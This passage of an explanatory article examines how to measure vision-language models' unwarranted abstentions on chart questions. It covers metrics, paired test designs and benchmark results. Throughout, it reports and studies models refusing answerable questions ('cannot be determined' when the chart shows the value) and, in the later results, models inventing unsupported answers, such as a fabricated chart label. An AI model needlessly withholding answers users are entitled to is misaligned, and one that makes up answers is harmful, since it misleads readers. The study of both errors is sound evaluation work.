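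Models are also better at naming useful information than at recognising that they need it. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare the sizes of objects in computer-generated rooms. Models that could pick out the most informative camera view when asked often failed to recognise that the current view was inadequate. A model's good answer to "what is missing?" may therefore be prompted by that question rather than explain why the model originally abstained.

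A user can also check by asking for the values first. For Lyon, the user can ask which axis values lie just below and above the top of the bar, and where the top falls between them. If the model replies 30, 40 and halfway, it has read everything it needs, and its claim about the chart was false. Wrong values point to a reading problem. For a question about two bars, the user can ask for each value and then the difference. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two verified values from a chart to build comparison, difference and sum questions, so a tester can check the readings separately from the arithmetic.

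A model that gives correct values may still have been unable to answer the original question unaided. *ChartProbe* (2026) gives an example of a model that gets a complex chart question wrong but correctly answers three simpler questions about the skills involved. Asking for a value can also prompt a guess. To check for this, the user can ask for the value of a city that is not in the chart. If the model supplies a number for that city too, its figure for Lyon is weak evidence that it read the bar.

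Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, took a similar precaution with photographs of people, places and species. They counted a model as recognising the subject only if it answered yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it then got a factual question about the subject wrong, they asked again with the name in the question, such as "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" A correct answer the second time suggested that the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture.

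The equivalent for a chart is to supply the same data as a table. If the model now answers, it could interpret the question and do the arithmetic, so it probably failed either to read the image or to commit to an estimate from it. If it still abstains, reading the chart cannot be the only obstacle. The question may be ambiguous, or the model may tend to abstain on questions of that kind. The table should not add information. Including Lyon's figure from ten years ago would make an unanswerable question answerable. Even an exact 35 is more precise than what an unlabelled bar shows, so "about 35" is a fairer entry.

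Changing the format can alter answers for other reasons. Javadov and colleagues gave models a network problem as either text or an image, each containing the same information. When they added the other version, a median of 34.4% of the answers changed. Vo and colleagues likewise caution that their categories describe how a model behaves under each test and do not establish the cause of an error. Success with a table therefore narrows down the possible causes but does not show which one is responsible.

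Asking for a range can reveal partial knowledge. A user might ask for the lowest and highest number of shops that Lyon's bar could represent. An answer of "34 to 36" contradicts the claim that the chart does not show the number, and it is narrow enough for a tolerance of 1 shop. An answer of "0 to 50" only repeats the limits of the axis, which could mean that the model cannot locate the bar or that it is being too cautious. For a city that is not in the chart, a narrow range would be made up. A single plausible range does not show how often the model's ranges contain the true value, which has to be measured over many questions with known answers.

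Finally, the user can repeat the question, each time in a new conversation so that earlier replies don't influence later ones. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the replies may differ. If seven out of ten replies are about 35 and three are "cannot be determined", the model can usually read the bar, and the original abstention was partly chance. Numbers scattered from 20 to 45 suggest that the model cannot read the bar, in which case abstaining may have been prudent. Ten abstentions don't show that the uncertainty is justified, since a model that treats every unlabelled bar as unreadable would also abstain every time. Agreement on a number doesn't show that it is correct either, because a model that matches Lyon to the wrong bar may do so every time.

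## How is unwarranted abstention measured?

Follow-up questions can expose a mistake in one reply, but measuring how often a model makes that mistake requires many questions already known to be answerable or unanswerable. The tester sorts the model's replies into five categories and counts each one. Among the answerable questions, *R* counts right answers, *W* wrong answers and *X* unwarranted abstentions. Among the unanswerable questions, *J* counts justified abstentions and *U* unsupported answers. *N* is the total number of questions.

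The false-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, or *X*/(*R* + *W* + *X*). *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside a false-answer rate, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. Many studies report other combinations of the five counts, and the choice can change which of two models looks better.

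### Two models compared

Suppose a test has 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable chart questions. On the answerable questions, model A abstains on 5, gets 80 right and gets 15 wrong, while model B abstains on 40, gets 55 right and gets 5 wrong. On the unanswerable questions, model A abstains on 60 and model B abstains on 95.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-abstention rate (lower is better) | *X*/(*R* + *W* + *X*) | 5% | 40% |
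| Accuracy on answerable questions | *R*/(*R* + *W* + *X*) | 80% | 55% |
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | *J*/(*J* + *U*) | 60% | 95% |
| Overall abstention rate | (*X* + *J*)/*N* | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Overall accuracy | (*R* + *J*)/*N* | 70% | 75% |
| Abstention precision | *J*/(*J* + *X*) | 92.3% | 70.4% |
| Abstention F1 | 2*J*/(2*J* + *X* + *U*) | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | given below | 0.59 | 0.59 |
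| Dual accuracy | pairs with both halves right / all pairs | 40–60% | 50–55% |

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that are justified. Abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the rate of correct abstention, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely a model's abstentions match the questions that call for them. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation:

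MCC = [*J*(*R* + *W*) − *XU*] / √[(*J* + *X*)(*J* + *U*)(*R* + *W* + *X*)(*R* + *W* + *U*)]

For model A, the MCC is (60 × 95 − 5 × 40) / √(65 × 100 × 100 × 135), or about 0.59. Model B gets the same score because its error counts are swapped, with 40 unwarranted abstentions and 5 unsupported answers against model A's 5 and 40. The MCC alone doesn't show that model B withholds eight times as many available answers as model A.

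Model A does better on the false-abstention rate, accuracy on answerable questions and precision. Model B does better on correct abstention, overall accuracy and F1. None of these figures is enough alone. A model that always abstains has a perfect rate of correct abstention, and one that always answers has a false-abstention rate of zero. Model B's 55% accuracy on answerable questions would be the same if it had misread 45 charts and never abstained. A perfect model would have an overall abstention rate of 50% on this test, but so would a model that abstained on exactly the wrong half.

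F1 does not depend on whether the answers are right. If all 95 of model A's answers to answerable questions were wrong, its F1 would still be 72.7%. A model can also get a high F1 by giving every question the same label, as on UA-Bench. On *TUBench*, a test described below, labelling every question unanswerable would give an average F1 of 65.4%, higher than the 60.5% scored by the best of 28 vision-language models.

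F1 and MCC also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose users ask nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, and both models keep their rates. On 900 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, model A makes 45 unwarranted abstentions and model B makes 360. Model A's F1 becomes 58.5% and model B's 34.2%, which reverses their order. Their MCCs, which were equal, become 0.54 and 0.33. The false-abstention rate and the rate of correct abstention don't depend on the mix, because each uses only one group of questions. They are the better pair to report, since nobody knows what share of people's chart questions is unanswerable.

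Studies sometimes use one name for different formulas. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, calculate abstention recall as *J*/(*W* + *U* + *J*), which treats a wrong answer to an answerable question as a failure to abstain. With that recall, model A's F1 falls from 72.7% to 66.7%. Madhusudhan and colleagues likewise adapt the MCC so that wrong answers count against a model:

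[*RJ* − (*W* + *U*)*X*] / √[(*R* + *W* + *U*)(*R* + *X*)(*J* + *W* + *U*)(*J* + *X*)]

This gives 0.49 for model A and 0.52 for model B, so model A's ten extra wrong answers break the tie.

*Dr. No* uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones. Its results on a test made mainly from photographs show why an ordinary average would mislead. An instruction encouraging abstention raised one model's correct abstention from 33.2% to 93.8% but cut its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%. The ordinary average rose from 35% to 50%, while the harmonic mean fell from 35.2% to 11.5%. The harmonic mean still does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from abstention and how much from wrong answers.

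### Paired items

If a test's unanswerable questions cover different subjects or use harder charts than its answerable ones, a model may abstain at different rates on the two sets for reasons other than answerability. Paired items reduce this problem because each pair contains an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question, with as little else changed as possible.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built the paired test MM-UPD from multiple-choice questions about images. They made 820 unanswerable versions by deleting the correct option, 919 by substituting options from another question, and 356 by pairing the question with a different image. They report accuracy on each half of the test and dual accuracy, which requires a model to succeed on both versions of a question. The model must also succeed with the options in every rotated order,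 so it rarely passes by guessing.

Dual accuracy depends on which questions a model gets right as well as how many. With 80 right answers and 60 justified abstentions, model A must have both in at least 40 and at most 60 of the 100 pairs. For model B, the limits are 50 and 55. Either model could therefore have the higher dual accuracy.

A model that always answers or always abstains has a dual accuracy of zero. A low score therefore does not show whether a model abstains too rarely or too often. On pairs in which one question lacked the correct option, the vision-language model CogVLM had a dual accuracy of 0.5% because it almost never abstained. After Miyai and colleagues added an instruction to choose "none of the above" if every option was wrong, it still scored only 3.8%, because it then chose that reply for most of the answerable questions too.

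Wilcox and colleagues made two text-only versions of each of 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. The answer-present version offers the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The answer-absent version replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models answered each version three times. Their abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% with the answer present, and rose by an average of only about 5 percentage points when it was absent.

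This rise shows how strongly a model responds to the missing answer, apart from its general tendency to abstain. It would be 55 points for both model A (60 − 5) and model B (95 − 40). In the Arctic test, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra had the largest rise, 11.1 points, abstaining on 63.0% of the answer-present questions and 74.1% of the answer-absent ones. It had the most unwarranted abstentions of the eight models, but would rank first by either abstention F1 or overall accuracy.

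Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct option is present, even though the models had to answer without the research papers. Some of those abstentions were probably sensible for a model that did not know the finding. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some answer keys may also be wrong. A chart test avoids the first problem because the model receives the evidence with the question.

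Deleting the correct option also tests something different from deleting the evidence. Suppose the bar for Lyon shows 35 shops and the options are 10, 20 and 50. A model that replies "none of these" has read the chart correctly, and a model that replies "the chart does not give the number" is wrong. *Dr. No* similarly describes missing-answer questions as closer to checking a list of options than to judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Testing that judgement requires an unanswerable version that lacks the data.

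### Pairs that give the answer away

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBench*, removed data from pictures of tables, which resemble charts more than photographs do. One table lists the misses and goals of several football players, and the question is whether the left midfielder or the centre midfielder took more shots. The left midfielder has 16 misses and 13 goals, or 29 shots, and the centre midfielder has 1 miss and 19 goals, or 20 shots. In the unanswerable version, the centre midfielder's misses are blank, so either player could have taken more shots. TUBench has 200 unanswerable table questions and 200 answerable ones.

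In this design, every unanswerable table has a blank cell and the answerable ones do not. A model could therefore abstain whenever it detects a blank, without working out whether the missing number matters. He and Chen looked for such shortcuts with a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activity of a vision-language model. The probe had to predict from the image, without the question, whether the question was answerable. It should do little better than chance on well-made pairs, but it was right more than 99% of the time on TUBench's tables.

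He and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They blanked irrelevant cells in 168 answerable tables, and the commercial models they tested did about as well on these as on the originals. This control indicates that those models were not relying on the blanks. The probe shows, however, that a model trained on such tables could learn to rely on them. Such a model would score well on TUBench but abstain unnecessarily on any table with an irrelevant blank.

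The wording can also reveal whether an item is answerable. On MM-UPD, a probe given only the question and options was correct about 90% of the time. When the options come from another question, for example, the text alone reveals the mismatch. He and Chen built their own test, VAD-R, partly to remove such cues.

Large changes cause a related problem by making unanswerable questions too easy to recognise. He et al. took 50 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying photograph and replaced each photograph with a random one. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 98% of the questions as unanswerable with the random photographs, up from 60% with the originals. High scores on mismatched images are therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a chart that shows almost everything needed to answer the question.

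Removing a number from a table does not always make a question unanswerable. Another TUBench question asks whether there is a shortage or a surplus at a price of $155. Buyers want 22,600 units at that price, but the quantity supplied is blank. At the next four prices, suppliers offer 9,400, 13,000, 16,600 and 20,200 units, an increase of 3,600 each time. The trend suggests a supply of 5,800 units at $155, and any supply below 22,600 means a shortage. The answer key lists "unanswerable", which is defensible if only the printed numbers count. But a model that inferred a shortage from the trend, or from the fact that supply normally rises with price, would be marked wrong despite reasoning well.

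### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Testers use several methods to recognise an abstention, and each can distort the false-abstention rate. The simplest is to tell the model to write a fixed phrase, such as "I don't know", when it cannot answer. A program can easily find this phrase, but it may count a differently worded abstention, such as "the chart gives no figure", as a wrong answer. The instruction may also encourage the model to abstain.

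Adding an abstention option to a multiple-choice question removes the ambiguity but changes the task. Eltahir and colleagues compared two formats on the same questions about long texts. In one, the model matched five questions to a shared list of options and could leave questions unmatched. In the other, it answered each question separately, with "none of these" as a printed option. The false-abstention rate was higher with the printed option for ten of eleven models. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rose from 4.6% to 16.4%, while the false-answer rate fell from 69.8% to 24.2%. The formats also differ in other ways, so the printed option may not account for the whole change. Still, Eltahir and colleagues are right that an abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing the question format.

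A program can detect abstentions in free-form replies by searching for typical phrases, as Madhusudhan and colleagues do. However, it can mistake a correct answer with a caveat for an abstention. For example, "The chart does not give an exact figure, but Lyon has about 35 shops" contains a typical abstention phrase and also the right answer. The search could also miss an abstention without a typical phrase, such as "that bar could mean anything". On charts without printed values, correct answers with caveats could often be mistaken for abstentions, which would inflate the false-abstention rate.

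A second AI model can read the whole reply and judge whether it is an abstention. Miyai and colleagues used ChatGPT for this. Their rules also gave credit on the unanswerable half if a model named the correct answer, which they had deleted from the options. That is fair to the model, but it means their accuracy on unanswerable questions is not strictly an abstention rate. A judge can also confuse whether the model abstained with whether it should have.

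### Hedged replies in a study of policy reports

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) show in *MARO* how much these decisions can matter. They tested systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from 245 Korean policy reports. Each system answered 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable text questions three times. One system retrieves eight passages and answers in a single step, with an instruction to reply that the information "cannot be confirmed" if the passages do not contain it. The other, MARO, uses five AI components to plan the search, retrieve passages, choose between drafts, write the answer and check it.

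A program sorted the replies into clean refusals, hedges and answers. A clean refusal contained the Korean for "cannot be confirmed" and had fewer than 400 characters. A hedge was a longer reply with that phrase, or a reply with one of seven other phrases about missing information. The program counted all other replies as answers.

The simple system refused all 10 unanswerable questions in every run, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones, a false-abstention rate of about 20%. MARO never refused outright, but it hedged on 7 to 9 of the unanswerable questions per run and on at most one of the answerable ones. Counting hedges as abstentions gives MARO a correct-abstention rate of 70–90% with almost no unwarranted abstentions, which makes it clearly the better system. Its correct-abstention rate is zero if hedges count as answers.

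Neither choice describes the replies well. When asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, MARO produced a reply with a note that the figure was not stated, followed by a description of general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. By contrast, the caveat in "about 35, though the bar has no label" accompanies an answer that the chart supports. A separate category for hedges keeps such replies visible, but a marker still has to check whether the figure in the hedge answers the question.

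The program agreed with human reviewers more often than an AI judge did. Of 80 human ratings of replies to the unanswerable questions, the program matched 67 and the AI judge matched 45. This test was easier for the program than it looks, because on those questions one system always refused cleanly and the other never did. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about borderline replies, and nobody checked how hedges were separated from answers. One of the six reviewers also misunderstood the task at first, rating whether a refusal would be appropriate instead of whether the reply was a refusal.

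Some of the simple system's 18 or 19 refusals were reasonable. The questions were answerable from the full set of reports, but the model had only the eight retrieved passages. In about half of the refusals, those passages included at least one that Khoeurn and colleagues had marked as evidence, but they included all of the marked evidence in only one refusal per run. It was the same question in all three runs, and the system refused it despite having the passages comparing commuting times in different areas. A chart test has a similar problem if software shrinks the image before the model receives it, since the labels may be legible in the original but not in the model's copy.

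### A test for charts

A test of unwarranted abstention on charts should start with questions that people have verified are answerable. Several people should answer each question from the chart alone, and the question should be kept only if their answers agree within the tolerance. An AI filter like the one used for POLYCHARTQA can't replace this step.

Each question also needs a label for how its answer is found, such as by copying a printed value or estimating from an axis. Without these labels, an average can hide a serious weakness. If a test has 80 questions with printed values and 20 that require an estimate, a model that abstains on half of the estimates and answers everything else has an overall false-abstention rate of only 10%.

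Each unanswerable question should differ from its answerable twin by one relevant fact, and it should be impossible to tell which is which from the image alone or the wording alone. One way to do this is to pair every chart with two questions and every question with two charts. In the following example, both charts show five cities and differ only in the name and height of one bar.

| | How many shops does Lyon have? | How many shops does Nice have? |
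|---|---|---|
| Chart with Lyon but not Nice | About 35 | Not shown |
| Chart with Nice but not Lyon | Not shown | About 20 |

Each chart and each question appears once in an answerable item and once in an unanswerable one, so a probe given only the image or only the question can do no better than chance. Similarly, some questions about charts with no numbers on the axis should ask for ratios, which remain answerable, so that a model cannot succeed by abstaining whenever the numbers are missing. People should also try to answer the unanswerable twins, in case a trend or a total reveals the answer, as it arguably does in the shortage question.

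Each question should state how close an estimate must be, for example "to within 2 shops". The lack of an exact figure on the chart is then not a good reason to abstain, and the marker knows which estimates to accept. Since this wording might make models more likely to answer, part of the test should repeat the questions without it.

The test must also check whether the model can read the values that each answer requires. The tester can ask for those values in a separate conversation, then repeat the original question and require a best estimate. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) makes a similar comparison with text. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to make 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. Before the change, the models' answers to those questions had scored an average of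 0.70 out of 1 for matching the correct wording, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer. Most of the new abstentions therefore replaced answers that had been at least partly right. If a chart test finds the same pattern, the model can read the charts and the problem is that it abstains anyway.

Testers should report right answers, wrong answers, hedges and abstentions separately for each route, and divide the unwarranted abstentions by whether the model passed the reading check. They should also give the exact prompt and the rule for recognising an abstention. Each route needs enough questions, because a model that abstains on 14% of questions of one type would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering 20 of them without abstaining. To rule out a false-abstention rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 60 questions for that route and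 no abstentions.

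## How often do models do this on charts?

Chart tests rarely report the false-abstention rate. Individual cases, such as the two models that wrongly declined the question about recycled plastic, show that the error happens but not how often. Most of the available evidence consists of accuracy scores, which do at least limit how high the rate can be. An unwarranted abstention counts as a failure to answer correctly, so

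*X*/(*R* + *W* + *X*) ≤ 1 − *R*/(*R* + *W* + *X*).

A model that answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly may have abstained on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, depending on how many of its failures were abstentions rather than wrong answers.

### Standard charts

By mid-2026, the best models almost never gave unwarranted "cannot determine" answers on standard charts. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), 53 multiple-choice questions that measure how well people read charts. Every question has an "Omit" option, and the prompt told the models to choose it when uncertain. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.73% correctly, so it can have chosen "Omit" at most 0.27% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9%, so its maximum is about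 5%. People average 65.5% on the test.

VLAT mostly uses real-world data, so a model may remember some answers instead of reading them from the charts. The reVLAT variant replaces the data with random values. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 93.3% on it, so at most 6.7% of its answers could have been unwarranted "cannot determine" responses.

Other models can score much higher, depending on the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on VLAT when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and 93.9% when it asked the model to describe the chart, extract the values and explain its reasoning. With the same change, xAI's Grok 4.20 rose from 37.9% to 75.0%. Some of the failures under the direct-answer prompt may have been "Omit" replies. Lee and colleagues also ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting, if it had one, so the direct-answer scores probably understate what the models can do. In a separate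 trial reported in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), the older GPT-5.2 scored 91.1% on VLAT.

These scores make many older results outdated as measures of chart reading. But the scores are weaker evidence about free-form questions, because answer options make estimating easier. If the options for Lyon were 15, 35 and 45 shops, a reader would only need to see that the bar ends between 30 and 40.

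### The SciVQA competition

The closest to a direct measurement comes from SciVQA, a 2025 competition on questions about 3,000 figures from scientific papers, mostly charts but also other figures such as trees and architecture diagrams. About one in seven of the questions is unanswerable. *Coling-UniA at SciVQA 2025* (Jaumann, Friedrich and Lienhart, 2025), a paper by the third-placed team, reports how often Pixtral Large, an open model from Mistral, was right when it abstained. Across nine versions of the prompt, 88.7% to 94.1% of its abstentions were correct, so between 6% and 11% were unwarranted.

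The false-abstention rate is much lower than that, because the test has six answerable questions for every unanswerable one. Let *k* be the number of unanswerable questions. If the model recognised all of them, then at the lowest precision it also abstained on

*k* × 0.113/0.887 ≈ 0.13*k*

answerable questions. There are 6*k* answerable questions, so the false-abstention rate is about 2.1%. At the highest precision it is about 1.0%. If the model missed some of the unanswerable questions, both rates are lower still.

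The rate on harder questions could be higher than the 2% average. Four of the six answerable types are yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. If every unwarranted abstention were on the other two types, which require a free-form answer, the rate on those would be up to 6.4%.

The result may also make the model look better than it is, because the answerable and unanswerable questions are easy to tell apart. Jaumann and colleagues warn that SciVQA's unanswerable questions mostly refer to material the model does not have, and often have little to do with what the figure looks like. A model can therefore avoid unwarranted abstentions without judging the evidence closely. The prompt also included each figure's caption and type, which a user with only a screenshot might not have.

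Other SciVQA results are harder to interpret because the competition ranked entries by how closely their answers matched the reference answers. That measure usually treats both a misread number and a false "unanswerable" as wrong. The second-placed system, described in *Instruction-tuned QwenChart for Chart Question Answering* (Ventura, Kleybolte and Zarcone, 2025), scored 79.0 out of 100 for word overlap, but that score does not show how often it abstained.

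*RE-SciVQA* (2026) describes a system with a possible trade-off between the two errors. One version added captions written by ChartGemma, a model specialised in charts. It scored 0.939 on unanswerable questions, the highest of the versions tested, and its developers describe it as more conservative. However, accuracy on free-form questions about visual features fell by 23.1%. The system could have abstained too often, or poor captions could have led it to wrong values. The second explanation is closer to the developers' own.

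### Low scores on normal questions

*ChartHal* tests many models on both kinds of question. Of its 1,062 questions about scientific charts, 239 are normal questions that fit the chart, and 344 are about something the chart lacks, such as a missing year or category. The rest are unrelated to the chart or contradict it. The models received only the chart and the question, with no instruction about when to abstain.

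| Model | Score on normal questions | Score when the information is absent | Ceiling on false-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.9% | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 30.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6% | 69.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.3% | 25.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36.0% | 0.9% | 64.0% |

The first four rows look like a trade-off in which models that recognise missing information more often also decline more questions they could answer. By that pattern, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B might have abstained on nearly half of the normal questions.

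The last row makes that explanation doubtful. Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 64% of normal questions, but it recognised missing information less than 1% of the time, so almost none of those failures are likely to have been abstentions. The 72-billion-parameter version did better on both kinds of question, but many of its failures on normal questions may also have been misreadings. Its actual rate of false abstention could therefore be far below 49%.

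The marking scheme adds a third kind of failure, which is overconfidence on open-ended questions. These make up about a third of the normal questions and ask for an interpretation or a forecast. GPT-4o marked each reply 0 or 1, so a misread value, an abstention and an overconfident forecast could all score 0, although overconfidence is closer to the opposite of over-abstention. The ceilings in the table also assume that every abstention on a normal question scored 0, but a cautious reply to an open-ended question might have passed.

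### The unanswerable questions in CharXiv and ChartQAPro

The prompts in CharXiv and ChartQAPro tell models how to reply if a question has no answer. In CharXiv, the expected reply is "not applicable". *ChartHal* tested two models on CharXiv's unanswerable questions with and without that instruction. The instruction raised accuracy from 1.4% to 76.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 18.0% to 56.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

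They conclude that such instructions make models too inclined to abstain. The experiment does not establish this, because it included no answerable questions. It is suspicious, though, that the smaller model outscored the larger one when given the instruction, since the larger one did better on every group of questions in the main test. This could be because the smaller model had started writing "not applicable" without much regard to the chart.

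ChartQAPro has 1,948 questions, of which 368 (about 19%) are unanswerable. A score on only those 368 has the same limitation as a score on CharXiv's unanswerable questions.

The reliability of the labels is another limit. Initial agreement between ChartQAPro's annotators was 66%. People can disagree about the value or wording of an answer as well as about whether one exists, so this does not mean a third of the labels are wrong. But even a few wrong labels matter when the false-abstention rate may be only a few per cent. If 3% of the questions labelled answerable had no answer, a perfect model would appear to have a false-abstention rate of 3%.

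### Hidden labels that a reader can work out

The chart test closest in design to the case of Lyon's unlabelled bar is SciFigBench, which Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) present in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* They blurred a single piece of text in bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. In 215 images, a reader could still work out the hidden text from the rest of the chart. For example, they blurred the number printed on a bar but left the vertical axis visible. In 228 others, they blurred something nobody could recover, such as the name of a dataset. They then asked eight models about the hidden text without mentioning the blur.

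When the text was unrecoverable, GPT-5.2 gave a definite answer 96% of the time and acknowledged a problem 8% of the time (a reply could do both). In one case it called a blurred category "Customer Support", a label that did not appear anywhere in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem 71% of the time, and no other model did so more than 19% of the time.

Oamen and colleagues report how often the models were right about text that a reader could work out, counting only the questions each model answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66% right, GPT-5.2 59%, and the weakest model 14%. A model that answered only 10 of the 215 questions and got 7 right would score 70%, higher than any of the eight models, despite a false-abstention rate of about 95%.

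GPT-5.2 named labels that nobody could read, so it probably seldom declined to name ones that could be worked out. Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most likely to say that it could not read something, but the published scores do not show whether it also did so when the axis supplied the answer. The judge model recorded whether each reply included an admission of a problem and whether it included an answer, so the rate of unwarranted "cannot determine" answers could be calculated from those records.

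The same study includes a set of unanswerable questions about facts that a chart of that kind does not show, such as whether a difference is statistically significant. A reply scored 1 for recognising that the chart could not answer the question, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for inventing an answer. Six of the eight models averaged about 0.9 or higher, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.95 and GPT-5.2 at 0.92. Models did worse when the question assumed the chart contained something it did not, such as a benchmark line. On those questions, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.77 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, averaged 0.63.

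### Diagrams with their papers

Some models tend strongly to abstain, at least on some material. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on MISS-QA, which uses overview diagrams from AI research papers. Each question points to a part of the diagram with a coloured box and asks, for example, why the researchers designed it that way. The model also receives the paper's main text, which usually contains the answer, so the benchmark tests finding information in a long document as much as reading an image.

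Of the 1,000 questions in the main test set, 225 have no answer in the paper. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on those 225 and on the whole set, from which accuracy on the 775 answerable questions follows. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, scored 93.3% on the unanswerable questions and 32.4% overall, so its accuracy on the answerable ones was

(1,000 × 32.4% − 225 × 93.3%) / 775 ≈ 14.7%.

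| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions (calculated) | Ceiling on false-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.8% | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0% | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 93.3% | 14.7% | 85.3% |

OpenAI's o4-mini and Phi-4-Multimodal are near opposite extremes. Phi-4-Multimodal scores not far from a program that always abstains. However, its failures on answerable questions could still include many wrong answers rather than abstentions, since it is a small model and the papers are long.

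Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are a better hint of over-abstention, because weakness is a less likely explanation for them. It recognised far more unanswerable questions than GPT-4o, but its accuracy on answerable questions was about ten percentage points lower. Unnecessary abstentions would produce this pattern, but so would being worse at finding passages in papers. The accuracy scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

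Phi-4-Multimodal, the model that looks most like a habitual abstainer on diagrams, looks like a habitual guesser on the charts in SciFigBench. It scored 0.56 on the plainly unanswerable questions, the lowest of the eight models, and acknowledged unrecoverable text only 5% of the time. The two tests differ in both prompts and material, so either could account for the change. Either way, a false-abstention rate measured on one kind of material is a poor guide to the rate on another.

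### The same data in six formats

The way data are presented can change whether a model abstains, even when the data and question are identical. In *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) showed models measurements of how much light passes through thin patterned surfaces at each wavelength. They asked which band of wavelengths contained the lowest point, with "cannot be determined" as one of the options. Each spectrum appeared as a table in four number formats and as a plot in two. The horizontal scale was either wavelength or photon energy, which carry the same information because one can be calculated from the other.

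In one part of the study, the researchers cut out a middle section of each spectrum that contained the lowest point. The question then had no answer. These are the abstention rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, set to a low level of reasoning:

| Format | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|
| Table, wavelength in nanometres | 100% |
| Table, wavelength in micrometres | 94% |
| Table, wavelength in scientific notation | 62% |
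| Table, photon energy | 0% |
| Plots, wavelength or photon energy | 0–19% |

Each rate comes from only 16 spectra (62% is 10 of 16), but chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 16 to 0. Row order explains little of the drop. A table sorted by increasing energy lists the wavelengths in reverse, but when Wang and colleagues restored the original order, abstention rose only from 0% to 6%.

The same model answered 99% of the questions correctly from plots of a related set of complete spectra, so poor plot reading is not a good explanation. It could find the lowest point when the plot showed it, but its answers usually did not account for the possibility that a visible gap contained a lower one.

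A second set of spectra tested whether models would abstain unnecessarily. Each question named a range of wavelengths. Sometimes the researchers removed the part of that range that contained the answer, and sometimes they removed data outside the range, so the question could still be answered. As in the Arctic test, the useful measure is the difference between the abstention rates in these two cases, which would be 100 points for a perfect model. GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning scored 55 points on tables, but no model without extra training scored above 16 on plots.

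Those low differences came from models missing gaps in the data. The commercial models' false-abstention rate was close to zero on incomplete spectra where the missing data were irrelevant to the question.

Further training produced the opposite error. The researchers fine-tuned d3-nano, a small open model that had never abstained on this second set, using examples in which every incomplete spectrum was unanswerable. The fine-tuned versions scored 88–100% on tables in the first part of the study, where every incomplete spectrum was also unanswerable. But many had learned to abstain whenever any data were missing. In one comparison, five of six training runs lost 27 to 99 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed only irrelevant data from a table. In six other runs, where the training examples included some incomplete but answerable spectra, none lost more than two points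 on tables, although results on plots were less stable.

The run that lost 99 points is the clearest case of extreme over-abstention in these studies.

### How the two errors compare

Most models in these tests give unsupported answers at a higher rate than they decline answerable questions. Of the 15 models in *ChartHal*, 13 recognised missing information less than half the time. On MISS-QA, 11 of 18 models scored below 50% on the unanswerable questions. GPT-5-mini failed 84% of the questions about absent information, while its false-abstention rate cannot have been much above 20%, even if all its failures on normal questions were abstentions.

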